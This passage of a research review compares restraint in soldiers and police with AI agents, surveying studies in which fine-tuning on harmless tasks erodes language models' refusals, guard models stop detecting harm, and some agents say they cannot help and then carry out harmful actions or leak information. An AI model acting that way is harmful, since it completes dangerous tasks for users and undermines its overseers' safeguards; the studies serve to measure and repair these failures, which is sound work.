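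Other police records have the same defect. The Marshall Project found that veterans in the Boston and Miami forces were more likely to have a complaint against them for using force. In Albuquerque, veterans were involved in a third of 35 fatal police shootings between 2010 and 2014, but that means little without the share of Albuquerque officers who were veterans. (The national figure was 19%.)

One of those officers, the Iraq veteran Martin Smith, did what people fear. In 2012 he answered a call about a suspicious black SUV and within seconds shot the unarmed driver through the window. The Marshall Project's *When Warriors Put On the Badge* (2017) cites court papers in which lawyers for the dead man's family said Smith had told colleagues that he "blacked out" and had a "PTSD moment". This account comes from one side in a lawsuit, but if it is true, it points to trauma more than to a habit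 from firearms training.

### Violence after coming home

Britain has better records. Macmanus, Dean and colleagues (2013), in *Violent offending by UK military personnel deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan*, linked a random sample of 13,856 serving and former personnel to the national police database. Of the 12,359 men, 11.0% had a record of violent offending at some point in their lives. King's College London's *UK military personnel at increased risk of violent offending* gives 8.7% for men in the general population. Among men under 30, the gap was much larger, at 20.6% of servicemen against 6.7% of the general population, even though servicemen had fewer offences overall.

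Those comparisons don't separate the effects of training from those of recruitment. The strongest predictors of violent offending were youth, low rank and a history of violence before joining. An official of a veterans' charity told the Associated Press (2013) that many recruits come from disadvantaged backgrounds where violence is more common.

Comparing servicemen with each other removes some of that problem. Deployment to Iraq or Afghanistan did not by itself predict violent offending, but having a combat role there did. Of the men in combat roles, 6.3% went on to offend violently, compared with 2.4% of those in other roles, a ratio of about 2.6. When Macmanus and colleagues adjusted for differences in background, the ratio fell to 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.03). So well over half of the raw excess seems to reflect differences between the men that existed before they deployed.

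The rest could be due to combat or training, because infantrymen get more of both than drivers and clerks do. Two other results point to combat rather than training. Men who experienced two to four traumatic events on deployment offended at 1.77 times the rate of those with one or none, though the rate was no higher after five or more (1.65 times). The rate was also about twice as high among men who misused alcohol afterwards or had PTSD. Being constantly on edge was the PTSD symptom most closely linked to violence.

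The offences ranged from threats to serious assault. A man who punches someone outside a pub is not repeating what he did at a pop-up target range. If the trained response itself had carried over into other settings, the evidence would be former soldiers shooting people in reaction to sudden movements. British criminal records could hardly show that, since few people in Britain have guns to hand.

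The evidence on authority is more suggestive. *Risk and protective factors for offending among UK Armed Forces personnel*, a later analysis of the same cohort, found that offending of every type rose after people left the service. Military discipline may have been restraining some of them, and if so, a safeguard that depends on authority stops working once that authority is gone. But people can also lose friends, home and income when they leave the forces, and mental health and alcohol problems predicted offending in this analysis too.

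American evidence differs from the British results. Cadenaro's thesis, which used a nationally representative sample of young people, found that veterans appeared less likely than others to be arrested after their service, and combat veterans less likely than other veterans. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. Together, the British and American results provide fair evidence that fighting makes some people violent in civilian life, but little sign that learning to shoot does.

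### What inquiries found in units that killed civilians

Statistics on thousands of people are of little help in explaining how restraint fails in a particular unit. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers met no resistance at My Lai in Vietnam but killed several hundred unarmed villagers. Lieutenant General William Peers, who led the army's inquiry, reported in 1970 that the soldiers had not been properly trained in the Hague and Geneva Conventions, the protection of non-combatants or the rules of engagement. The army had issued pocket cards on the treatment of civilians and prisoners, but these made little impression.

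Peers gave other causes besides poor teaching. The company had lost men to mines and booby traps in the preceding weeks, many of its members despised the Vietnamese, and its officers had led them to expect that everyone in the village would be an enemy. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed his aircraft between the troops and a group of villagers. All of these men had been through the same army's weapons training, so the training alone can't explain why some fired and others didn't.

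My Lai also counts against Grossman's safeguard, because Lieutenant William Calley ordered men to shoot people they were guarding, and some obeyed.

Major General Paul Brereton's inquiry into Australian special forces in Afghanistan, published in 2020, found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. That standard is well short of criminal proof. It was, or should have been, clear that the victims were non-combatants or prisoners who could no longer fight, and none of the killings was a doubtful decision made in the heat of battle.

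Brereton put much of the blame on a "warrior culture" in parts of the special forces and on patrol commanders whose standing made them hard to challenge. He reported that some of these commanders had junior soldiers shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, a practice called blooding. Soldiers also planted weapons or radios beside bodies to make the deaths look lawful. Those soldiers already knew the rule, so they would have learned nothing new from more lessons on the law.

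These soldiers were among the most skilled and carefully selected in the country, so skill doesn't guarantee restraint. But the case doesn't show that skill destroys restraint, since most people with the same training were not implicated. The men could tell a prisoner from a fighter and shot prisoners anyway, so the problem was not what signal detection theory calls sensitivity.

*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), an ICRC study that included the Australian army, had already argued that what soldiers learn from each other can strengthen or undo what they learn in class. It concluded that restraint is more durable when soldiers regard abuse as "not who we are" than when they know only that it is illegal. Bell's veterans gave this some support, but Brereton's findings show that a unit's identity can also weaken restraint, because in some of those patrols a young soldier who wanted to belong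 had a reason to kill a prisoner.

### The American dispute over lethality

Pete Hegseth, who became US defence secretary in January 2025, made lethality his main aim for the armed forces. In February he dismissed the most senior lawyers of the army and the air force, and in September he told several hundred generals and admirals that he would end overbearing rules of engagement. He argues that restrictive rules make soldiers hesitate, that hesitation gets Americans killed, and that lawyers far from the fighting should not second-guess decisions that soldiers make in seconds.

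Critics, including former military lawyers and Democrats in Congress, reply that the rules keep soldiers within the law and so protect them from prosecution. They add that killing civilians turns the population against the force, and that a commander without independent legal advice has nobody to tell him an order is unlawful. The dispute intensified after American forces attacked a suspected drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean that September and then killed survivors in a second strike. The administration said the second strike was lawful, while many experts on the law of war said the law protects shipwrecked people from attack.

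Hegseth and his critics disagree partly about which mistake is worse. Hegseth gives more weight to failing to shoot an attacker, and his critics to shooting a civilian by mistake, so they would set different criteria for shooting even if they agreed on the facts. But this applies only to split-second decisions, because a soldier with a prisoner in front of him, or a crew watching survivors in the water, has time to see who they are.

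In the surveys from Iraq, nine experiences accounted for the link between time there and insulting civilians. One was being in danger and unable to respond because of the rules of engagement. Soldiers evidently did face this situation, and it may have made them resent the people the rules protected. But the nine also included being ambushed and coming under sniper fire, and the results can't show that looser rules would have led to better conduct.

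Bell argues that training in restraint can make units more disciplined and more effective, especially where many civilians are present. He may be right, but his surveys measured attitudes and emphasis, not how well anyone fought. Hegseth claims that the rules led to American deaths, but he lacks a count of soldiers who died because they held fire to compare with the number of civilians who survived because other soldiers did.

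## Trials of training meant to improve judgment under pressure

Hegseth and his critics argue about restraint without figures on what happens when a force teaches it, but police forces have begun to supply some. Several have given serving officers courses meant to change when they use their weapons and powers, without changing the weapons or powers themselves, and researchers have compared these officers with untrained ones. This evidence is recent. Engel and Cherkauskas (2026), in *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training*, note that a 2020 review found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mostly in nursing and psychiatry and none in policing.

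### Gaining time in Louisville and Indianapolis

ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics) is the course with the most field evaluations. The Police Executive Research Forum, a police research organisation, designed it in 2016 for encounters with people in crisis who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. Officers learn to recognise a crisis, talk to the person and work through a decision model. They also learn to pause and to keep a "reaction gap", enough distance to respond if the person attacks. An officer who stands well back from a man with a knife has more time to find out what he wants than one within arm's reach.

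In Louisville, Kentucky, 1,049 officers took the ICAT de-escalation course over two eight-hour days between February and November 2019. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues put the city's nine patrol divisions into three groups and drew lots for the order of training (*Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, 2020). Groups still waiting for training served as a comparison for those already trained. After training, officers used force against 28% fewer people. Injuries to citizens fell by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The researchers published the same results in a journal as *Assessing the impact of de-escalation training on police behavior* (2022).

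The lottery gives less protection against chance than one would expect from the number of officers, because three groups can go through training in only six orders. Even if the course did nothing, the order that made it look most effective would come up one time in six. The researchers could call the result significant only by relying on a statistical model that also uses the monthly counts within each division.

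Louisville's police department was also changing its rules. Officers used force about 51 times a month from 2010 to 2014 and about 40 times a month from 2015 to 2018, after the department began revising its force policy. That 22% fall came before anyone had taken ICAT, and it is not much smaller than the fall the researchers credit to the course. The department made further policy changes during the trial, including new limits on traffic stops in August 2019. A staggered trial can in principle separate the effect of a rule that applies to everyone at once from that of a course that reaches divisions at different times, but a trial with three steps can't do so very precisely.

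Mostly the same team repeated the trial in Indianapolis, where a shortage of officers had led the department to cut the course to eight hours and drop the practice scenarios. In *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025) followed 1,563 officers who trained in three waves between May 2022 and May 2023. In the first year or so after training, officers used force against 19.6% fewer people and injured 25.2% fewer. Most of the reduction remained after 18 months. Injuries to officers did not clearly change.

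Arrests also fell, by 15.3%, and force is most likely during an arrest. If both figures are right, force per arrest fell by only about 5%, which is also the researchers' lower estimate of the training's effect. Their lower estimate for injuries is 11.5%. It's hard to say whether the true effects are closer to the lower or upper estimates. Some of the drop in arrests may be due to the training, since an officer who calms someone down may no longer need to arrest him. But officers who have started avoiding trouble also make fewer arrests.

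The surveys in Indianapolis cast doubt on whether the officers had learned a new skill. Fewer than half said the course taught them anything new. Four months later, their attitudes to using force had mostly returned to where they began, but they were still using less force. Officers told the researchers that other courses and policies already stressed de-escalation, and the department's force reports now included a question about which de-escalation tactics an officer had tried. Perhaps officers mainly learned from the course what their department wanted and would check. That would support the view that incentives determine how much restraint people show.

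### Considering other explanations in Chicago

A course in Chicago addressed a different weakness, the tendency of people under strain to act on the first explanation that occurs to them. In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) give the example of an officer who sees something glint in the hand of a man shouting in a dark alley, takes it for a weapon and draws his own.

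The Situational Decision-making course consisted of four four-hour sessions, usually several weeks apart. Officers learned to notice errors such as assuming the worst or taking a refusal as a personal insult. They practised describing a scene as a camera would record it, without guessing at anyone's motives. They worked through about 12 scenarios in a simulator, where a trainer controlled the replies of a life-sized figure on a screen. About 60% of the scenarios were threatening. After each scenario, trainers asked officers what they had seen, why they had acted as they did and what else might have been going on.

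Dube and colleagues randomly assigned about half the officers in each of 92 combinations of unit and shift to the training, 1,059 of 2,070 in all. The others took different courses in the same period. This design is much stronger than the one in Louisville because trained and untrained officers worked the same shifts under the same rules, so a new policy or a stricter commander can't easily explain a difference between them. But they also worked alongside each other, and if untrained officers picked up some of the training from their partners, the trial would understate the training's effect.

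Over the next four months, the trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less often. They also made 23% fewer arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, where irritation may play a part. The monthly rates imply roughly 150 uses of force in the untrained group and 120 in the trained group, so the estimate for force is far from exact. The effect seemed to fade. Over a full year the reduction in force was 12%, and the estimates for the later months were too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the original effect. Lethal force was too rare to study, with 20 incidents among all the officers in a year.

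Like the Dallas shooting records, the field results in nearly all these trials mix justified with unjustified force, so a fall in the use of force could mean fewer false alarms or more misses. Simulator tests four months after the course help distinguish the two. Instructors who did not know which officers had taken the course recorded what each officer did in three scenarios. Trained officers were more likely than untrained ones to shoot people who posed a direct and deadly threat, and no more likely to shoot anyone else. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity had improved. Greater caution alone would have made them less likely to shoot people who posed a deadly threat.

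Trained officers had spent more time in the simulator, which may have given them an advantage. But they also did better on the other tests, which were new to everyone. In one, officers saw photographs of ambiguous scenes for three seconds and chose an innocent or a criminal explanation. Those who had taken the course remembered more details that counted against the explanation they chose. In another, officers watched a video of a gunman who fires at someone, then drops his weapon and raises his hands. After he surrendered, trained officers lowered both their estimate of the threat and the force they would use by more than untrained officers did.

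Officers who took the course chose an explanation for the photographs faster than untrained officers, perhaps because they had already thought of the alternatives. Dube and colleagues had expected them to take longer, although the trainers had never told them to slow down. The result gives some reason to doubt that judgment and speed compete, but classifying a photograph involves much less pressure than facing a gunman.

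The researchers who designed the course also evaluated it, but they limited their freedom to pick flattering results by publishing in advance the main outcomes they would measure. These included use of force and minor arrests, both of which fell.

### Role play in place of drills

An English trial comes closest to comparing drilled responses with practised judgment. Police forces in England and Wales had long used repetitive drills to teach officers how to restrain people, aiming to "automate" the physical techniques. *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues, 2024) says researchers had criticised this training for encouraging officers to use force pre-emptively and preparing them badly for stressful conflicts.

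The College of Policing, which sets standards for the profession, replaced the drills with role play. In the new two-day course, officers in Avon and Somerset acted out five situations: custody, a domestic incident, a street fight, a search and an encounter with a vulnerable person. They took turns as the police officer, the member of the public and an observer. Resistance varied each time from full compliance to serious violence, so officers entering a scene did not know whether they would need to use force. Trainers could stop the scene to discuss a decision, and taught a physical technique only when officers struggled with it.

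The trial followed 1,843 officers over a year in which all of them took the course. In a typical week, 11.2% of those who had not yet taken it used force at least once. The course cut this by between 0.9 and 1.2 percentage points, or 8 to 11%. The chance that an officer would be involved in injuring a member of the public fell by about a third. (The definition of force is broad and includes handcuffing someone who cooperates, but the clearest reduction was in physical force such as restraint.)

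Officers trained when their annual refresher fell due, not in random order. Those due later had used force slightly less often before the trial, and Sanders and colleagues adjusted for this. A bigger problem is that the trained officers had just taken a refresher, while the comparison officers had last taken the old course up to a year earlier. A fresh round of drills might also have reduced force for a while. Even if the change of method mattered, the trial can't show whether role play taught restraint or the drills had been eroding it. To find out, a police force would have to assign some officers to a fresh round of drills, some to role play and some to neither.

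### Courses that did not reduce force

Engel and Cherkauskas found eight sufficiently rigorous field studies of de-escalation courses in the United States. Only two of the six courses in those studies, ICAT and the Chicago course, reduced the use of force. The table also includes the English trial.

| Place and course | Officers trained | Hours | Use of force | Members of the public injured | Officers injured |
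|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville, ICAT | 1,049 | 16 | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis, ICAT without scenarios | 1,563 | 8 | −20% | −25% | No clear change |
| Camden, ICAT | 432 | Not stated | −40% against other forces | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chicago, Situational Decision-making | 1,059 assigned | 16 | −23% | Uncertain | 48% fewer days lost to injury |
| Avon and Somerset, role play | 1,843 | 12 | −8 to −11% | About −33% | No clear change |
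| Cincinnati, local course based on ICAT | 893 | 12 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tempe, PATROL | 216 | 10 | No clear change overall | −58% | No clear change |
| Virginia Beach, Basic Skills of Influence | 294 | 11 | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson, T3 | 451 | 13–27 | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |

The Camden result is weaker than the 40% reduction suggests. That figure comes from comparing Camden's police department with 36 others in New Jersey, and an analysis of individual officers found no significant effect on serious use of force.

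Some of the trials with disappointing results were too small to show whether the training worked. At Chicago's rate, 216 untrained officers would use force about 100 times in a year, and a drop to 80 could easily happen by chance. In Tempe and Virginia Beach, researchers who watched body-camera footage saw trained officers using more of the skills they had learned, so the training carried over to their work, although it did not measurably reduce their use of force.

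Cincinnati's result is harder to explain than Indianapolis's. Its course drew on ICAT, trained 893 officers and kept the scenarios that Indianapolis left out, yet neither use of force nor injuries clearly changed. Engel led the evaluations in Cincinnati and in the two cities where ICAT succeeded. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that splitting the Cincinnati course into three separate blocks may have weakened it. But Chicago's sessions were also weeks apart, and its officers used less force. A simpler explanation may be that such courses have a smaller average effect than the Louisville results suggest.

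### Rehearsal under stress, and a course in a war

In the Dutch experiment with plastic bullets, frightened officers shot more people who were surrendering, so training that works only on calm officers may fail when it is needed. Andersen and Gustafsberg (2016), in *A Training Method to Improve Police Use of Force Decision Making*, ran a small randomised trial in Finland of training meant to help officers control their physical reactions to stress. The trained officers controlled those reactions better than the comparison group, were more aware of their surroundings and made more correct decisions about force. It was a pilot, and Andersen and Gustafsberg conclude only that the method deserves further study. Counting correct decisions measures restraint more closely than counting uses of force, but the decisions were made in training exercises, not in police work.

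Scenarios have to be realistic to produce much stress. Andersen, Pitel and colleagues (2016), in *Highly realistic scenario based training simulates the psychophysiology*, measured the physical reactions of 24 officers in two SWAT teams, which police send to the most dangerous incidents. The officers' bodies reacted to highly realistic scenarios much as active-duty officers' bodies did to real emergencies. Classroom scenarios produced hardly any stress. This is a good reason to doubt that a calm classroom exercise tests judgment under pressure, but it doesn't show that frightening officers improves their judgment.

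Soldiers at war are much harder to study. Warner and colleagues surveyed soldiers in an American brigade before and after they received ethics training during a deployment to Iraq. Fewer reported mistreating civilians after the training. However, the researchers had no untrained brigade for comparison, and in the army's own survey, reports of misconduct fell late in a tour anyway. Reports could therefore fall after a course in the second half of a tour even if the course had no effect. The soldiers' leaders had also just told them which conduct was unacceptable, which may have made them less willing to admit to it.

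The brigade's training is still encouraging because the soldiers' survey answers changed even though they were already armed, experienced and exposed to combat. This suggests that their earlier conditioning hadn't made them impossible to teach. But the answers concerned how soldiers treated civilians in general, so we can't tell from them whether anyone became better at deciding when to shoot.

### Which parts of the courses mattered

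The courses that reduced force share several features. No field trial compared a full course with a version missing one of these features, so the evidence on each feature alone comes mostly from laboratory studies.

| Feature | Where it was part of a course | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice cases in which the right choice is to hold back | Chicago, Avon and Somerset | In laboratory games, people shot fewer friends when friends were common. Researchers did not test whether the caution lasted |
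| Feedback on hasty or wrongful action | Chicago, Avon and Somerset | None that separates feedback from practice |
| More time or distance before deciding | Louisville, Indianapolis | Taylor's randomised simulator experiment, in which officers with a lowered muzzle fired fewer wrongful shots |
| Rehearsal under stress | Chicago, Finland | None. Realistic scenarios produce stress, but the studies did not compare learning with and without it |

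The evidence is strongest for time and distance, since Taylor tested them separately. An officer uses them to arrange the encounter so that a slower decision is safe enough. Unusually, this doesn't require the officer to be any better at recognising a threat.

There is a strong argument for including practice cases in which officers should hold back, but little direct evidence. Chicago's training included such cases, but 60% of its scenarios were threatening, so officers had little reason to leave the course less alert. Dube and colleagues point out that a course with mostly harmless scenarios might have taught officers to expect no danger, which would have reduced their use of force and put them at risk.

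Feedback may matter more than the simulator. Chicago had trained all its recruits in simulators since 2014, so many officers in the comparison group had used one before. Dube and colleagues say their course differed because instructors questioned officers after each scenario. An officer who shoots a man holding a phone discovers the mistake in any simulator, but one who shoots an armed man too early may think he did well until somebody asks what else he could have done. But the classroom lessons were also new and could account for the whole effect.

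Scenario practice does not seem to be essential for reducing force, since Indianapolis reduced force without it and Cincinnati used it but did not achieve a reduction. The comparison is crude because the two cities differed in many other ways. In Indianapolis, years of emphasis on de-escalation may have had the effect that scenarios have elsewhere.

Physical skill may also help, since an officer who can hold a struggling man without hurting him has less need to strike him. In *From pain compliance to leverage-based control*, Huff, Zauhar and Agniel (2024) evaluated a 120-hour course in Saint Paul, Minnesota, that combined de-escalation with controlling people by leverage instead of pain. They reported less severe force and fewer injuries afterwards. If that is right, some training for capable action supports restraint.

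How often officers need to repeat a course is unknown. The benefits seemed to fade within a year in Chicago but lasted 18 months in Indianapolis, where the department kept stressing the same message. Officers there who felt that colleagues and supervisors supported the training said they used it more, but fewer than a quarter of the supervisors reported frequently doing anything specific to reinforce it.

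### Did officers pay for their restraint?

None of the trials that measured injuries to officers found an increase, although critics of de-escalation training had predicted that it would get officers hurt by making them hesitate. The best results were a 36% fall in officer injuries in Louisville and a near halving of days lost to injury in Chicago. The Chicago figure is somewhat doubtful because it includes injuries from car crashes and falls, the researchers had not planned to examine it, and the effect had begun to fade by the fifth month. It is probably safer to expect no clear change, as was found in Indianapolis, Cincinnati, Tempe, and Avon and Somerset.

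Trained officers also mostly remained active. In Chicago, they made as many traffic stops, recovered as many guns and were as active overall as untrained officers. In Avon and Somerset, arrests rose by 4% in the year of the trial, and searches fell by 20%, compared with 26% nationally. The exception was Indianapolis, where arrests fell by 15%, and nobody has established whether that drop harmed the city.

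These figures can't show whether the training would make an officer facing a gunman hesitate for half a second and die, which is the critics' worst fear. Such deaths are so rare that a trial with a thousand officers would almost certainly miss a change in them. ICAT doesn't cover encounters with people who have guns, and police in England and Wales seldom carry guns, so most of the evidence concerns encounters in which waiting is less likely to be fatal. Only the Chicago simulator test compared how trained and untrained officers responded to deadly attackers, and it found that officers who had practised looking for other explanations were more likely to shoot.

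## Fine-tuning experiments: refusals after training on harmless tasks

Several teams have trained language models only on harmless tasks and measured how often the models refused harmful ones before and after. Their results need to be compared with a baseline, because many models already showed less restraint as agents than in conversation before this training.

### Refusals learned in conversation

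Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks for an agent with a web browser and a matching chat request for each. In chat, the request might be to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number. The browser agent had to write and send the email, usually on an imitation website. Without trick wording, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. As agents, GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22% and Claude 3 Opus 11%.

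The length of an agent's instructions, or the tool descriptions in them, might have distracted the models. To test this, the researchers put a web page of about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 became clearly more compliant. Giving the models dummy tools also made little difference. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained the models to refuse while working as agents. If so, GPT-4o had learned to refuse requests made in conversation, and it refused less often in a browser because that cue was missing, not because its restraint had worn away.

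Some agents apologised and then acted anyway. One GPT-4o agent wrote twice that it could not help with research into smuggling cash, then clicked the search button. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found similar behaviour in all six models they tested. In 219 runs, a model attempted the forbidden action through tool calls and then refused in its final reply, even though it had been instructed to check first that the action was authorised.

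Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, counted only harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When they made matching requests with tools available, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Command R had the lowest rate of the five, partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools less often than it should have on harmless requests.

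The gap persists in newer models. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests accompanied by images, with and without tools such as zooming. Tools raised the rate at which models failed to refuse in all 11, by between 2.3 and 12.6 percentage points. The rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These gaps are much smaller than GPT-4o's 62 points, but they don't show that developers have fixed most of the problem, because these models mostly had to answer a question about a picture, whereas GPT-4o had to carry out a task.

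Missing training may be only part of the explanation. When Takehi and colleagues repeated the original request just before the final answer, failures to refuse fell by 7.6%. A fake zoom tool that returned the unchanged picture led to as many failures as a real one. So a model that has learned to refuse a request can still fail to refuse it after several steps of work, even if those steps gave it no new information.

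### What harmless practice added and removed

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on records of ordinary, completed web-browsing tasks and, separately, on similar records of coding tasks. They also fine-tuned two commercial models on the coding records. They then tested each agent on harmless tasks and on harmful ones, such as buying illegal drugs online or running dangerous code.

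| Model and kind of training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 33% → 64% | 26% → 7% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 21% → 55% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 49% → 60% | 3% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, coding | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
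| Qwen2.5 7B, coding | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini, coding | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

All eight agents completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, by 22 points on average. Refusals fell by only 7 points on average, so that drop can account for about a third of the increase. Most of the rest came from harmful tasks that the untrained agents had neither refused nor managed to finish. GLM-4's web agent refused 4% of harmful tasks both before and after training, yet its completions rose from 21% to 55%. The untrained agent had done less harm because it was less able to act. The added harm matters to victims whatever its cause, but only the fall in refusals is evidence that training eroded restraint.

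Restraint eroded most clearly in Llama's coding agent. After training, it succeeded at harmless tasks as often as before, but it refused far fewer harmful tasks and completed more of them. GPT-4o mini, which had refused the most before training, kept nearly all its refusals, and Qwen2.5's web agent refused more than before. Developers can't assume that every model will lose restraint, or use a model's gain in skill to predict how much it will lose.

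Refusals fell in six of the eight cases, even though no rule in these records stood in the way of a better result. If incentives alone decided restraint, this should not have happened. The fall could mean that practice in acting erodes restraint, but Hahm and colleagues could not isolate that effect because they did not fine-tune comparison copies on material that involved no action. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems, which are hardly practice in acting, also weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful examples did. Further training by imitation may therefore disturb refusals whatever the subject, in which case agents are vulnerable mainly because developers train them so much.

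Refusing a harmful request is only one form of restraint. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent leaks information while it works. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 4.6% of runs before fine-tuning and 15.5% after fine-tuning on harmless examples of tool use. Copies trained on records from adversarial scenarios leaked in about 24% of runs, and filtering those records first made no real difference. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that the loss of restraint extends to what an agent does without being asked.

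### Changing the first words of the response

Fine-tuning changed how the agents began their responses. Before training, all of Llama's refusals of harmful web tasks started with "I cannot". After training, when told to buy cocaine, the model gave a 99% probability to the symbol that opens a description of its next click. Every response it had trained on started with an action, and it now started with one whatever the task. This resembles what psychologists call a habit, with the instruction as the cue.

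Hahm and colleagues first tried forcing the fine-tuned agent to begin its responses with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22% to 10%, and its success on harmless coding tasks fell by 44%.

The proposed remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), begins the agent's response with an opening that leaves it free to help or refuse, and the agent continues from there. Another language model writes five candidate openings in each of 20 rounds. Each candidate's score is the share of harmful tasks the agent refuses plus the share of harmless tasks it does not refuse, and the best candidates serve as examples for the next round. One of the resulting openings states that the agent helps with constructive tasks and refuses harmful ones.

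With the prefix, refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 66 points for web agents and 45 points for coding agents. Success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points on average, and by at most about 3 points in the open models. Gemini's coding agent had a larger drop, from 84% to 79%. Teaching refusals by further fine-tuning reduced performance much more in one small agent tested in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026). Its score on multi-step tool tasks fell from 64% to 17% because it had learned to avoid using tools.

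PING doesn't restore restraint in every agent. With the prefix, Llama's coding agent still refused only 36% of harmful tasks, and 39% with a separate guard model added. The method also requires control over the start of the model's output, which the companies behind GPT-4o mini and Gemini do not allow. For those models, the researchers added text to the end of the user's request instead. This worked well for Gemini, but Llama's web agent refused only 14% of harmful tasks when the text was added there, compared with 79% when it opened the response.

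If a sentence can bring back so many refusals, fine-tuning probably did not erase the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools" in the fine-tuned agents. When they artificially strengthened the signal it detects in Llama's web agent, refusals rose from 0% to 96%. In signal detection terms, the agent's sensitivity seems to have survived while its criterion for refusing changed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that fine-tuning on harmless tasks disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of harm into a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy both to lose and to recover.

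Gupta and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this account. In the models they studied, a weaker internal refusal signal predicted unsafe tool calls, but restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. An agent may need to learn what a safe action looks like as well as when to refuse.

### Fine-tuning the filter

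The filters that developers put in front of agents are often language models, known as guard models. Developers sometimes fine-tune these models for a particular field, which can make them lose their ability to spot harm.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0% for Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for LlamaGuard.

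The 85-point collapse is less informative than it sounds. The test had only 20 prompts, and a program looked for keywords to decide whether the guard had refused. After fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's replies were "ambiguous", neither refusing nor helping, so it had stopped functioning rather than become permissive. How many harmful requests get through would depend on whether the surrounding software blocks a request when it can't read the guard's verdict. The keyword method also suits these models badly, since 90% of LlamaGuard's replies were ambiguous before fine-tuning.

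A broader test of WildGuard is more convincing. It used four collections of harmful prompts, with another guard model as judge, and the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the damage to specialisation. A general-purpose model uses its internal activity for many tasks, but a guard model is built to separate harmful from harmless requests, and may do so along a few directions in that activity. This is efficient, but training that disturbs those directions can destroy its whole ability to tell the requests apart. In Granite Guardian, 77% of the change caused by fine-tuning fell within the directions that mattered for safety, and the measured distance between harmful and harmless requests dropped to zero.

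The explanation is plausible for Granite Guardian, though a model that had broken down for any reason might look the same. It fits WildGuard less well, because one of the two measures of separation rose slightly while the model's refusals fell. The researchers attribute that loss to a later stage of the decision. During fine-tuning, their remedy penalizes changes to the directions that carry the distinction, and does so more heavily when the new task conflicts with safety. With this remedy, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts, and successful attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, below the original rate. So developers can adapt a guard model to new work and preserve its ability to detect harmful prompts, provided that they build this protection into the training.

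### Shorter reasoning

A soldier who fires sooner has less time to stop. The nearest equivalent for a language model is writing less reasoning before it answers. Developers shorten this reasoning to save time and money. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with shortened reasoning to the originals on 400 harmful requests. For Qwen3-8B, on which the paper tested the most shortening methods, it also measured how much of a set of harmful agent tasks the model completed.

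| Version of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on harmful requests (tokens) | Safe responses | Harmful agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 682 | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| L1, exact length | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| L1, maximum length | 505 | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Instruction to be concise | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| Preference training | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% |

The two versions of L1, which uses reinforcement learning to control the length of reasoning, scored 10 to 11 points lower on harmful requests and completed more harmful agent tasks. A pruned version of QwQ-32B-Preview also lost 10 points. Zeng and colleagues' own variant of Qwen3-8B lost 3.8 points. They trained it on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply was shorter and better, so it learned to be brief where that didn't make its replies worse. Its reasoning on standard maths tests became 19% shorter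 with no loss of accuracy.

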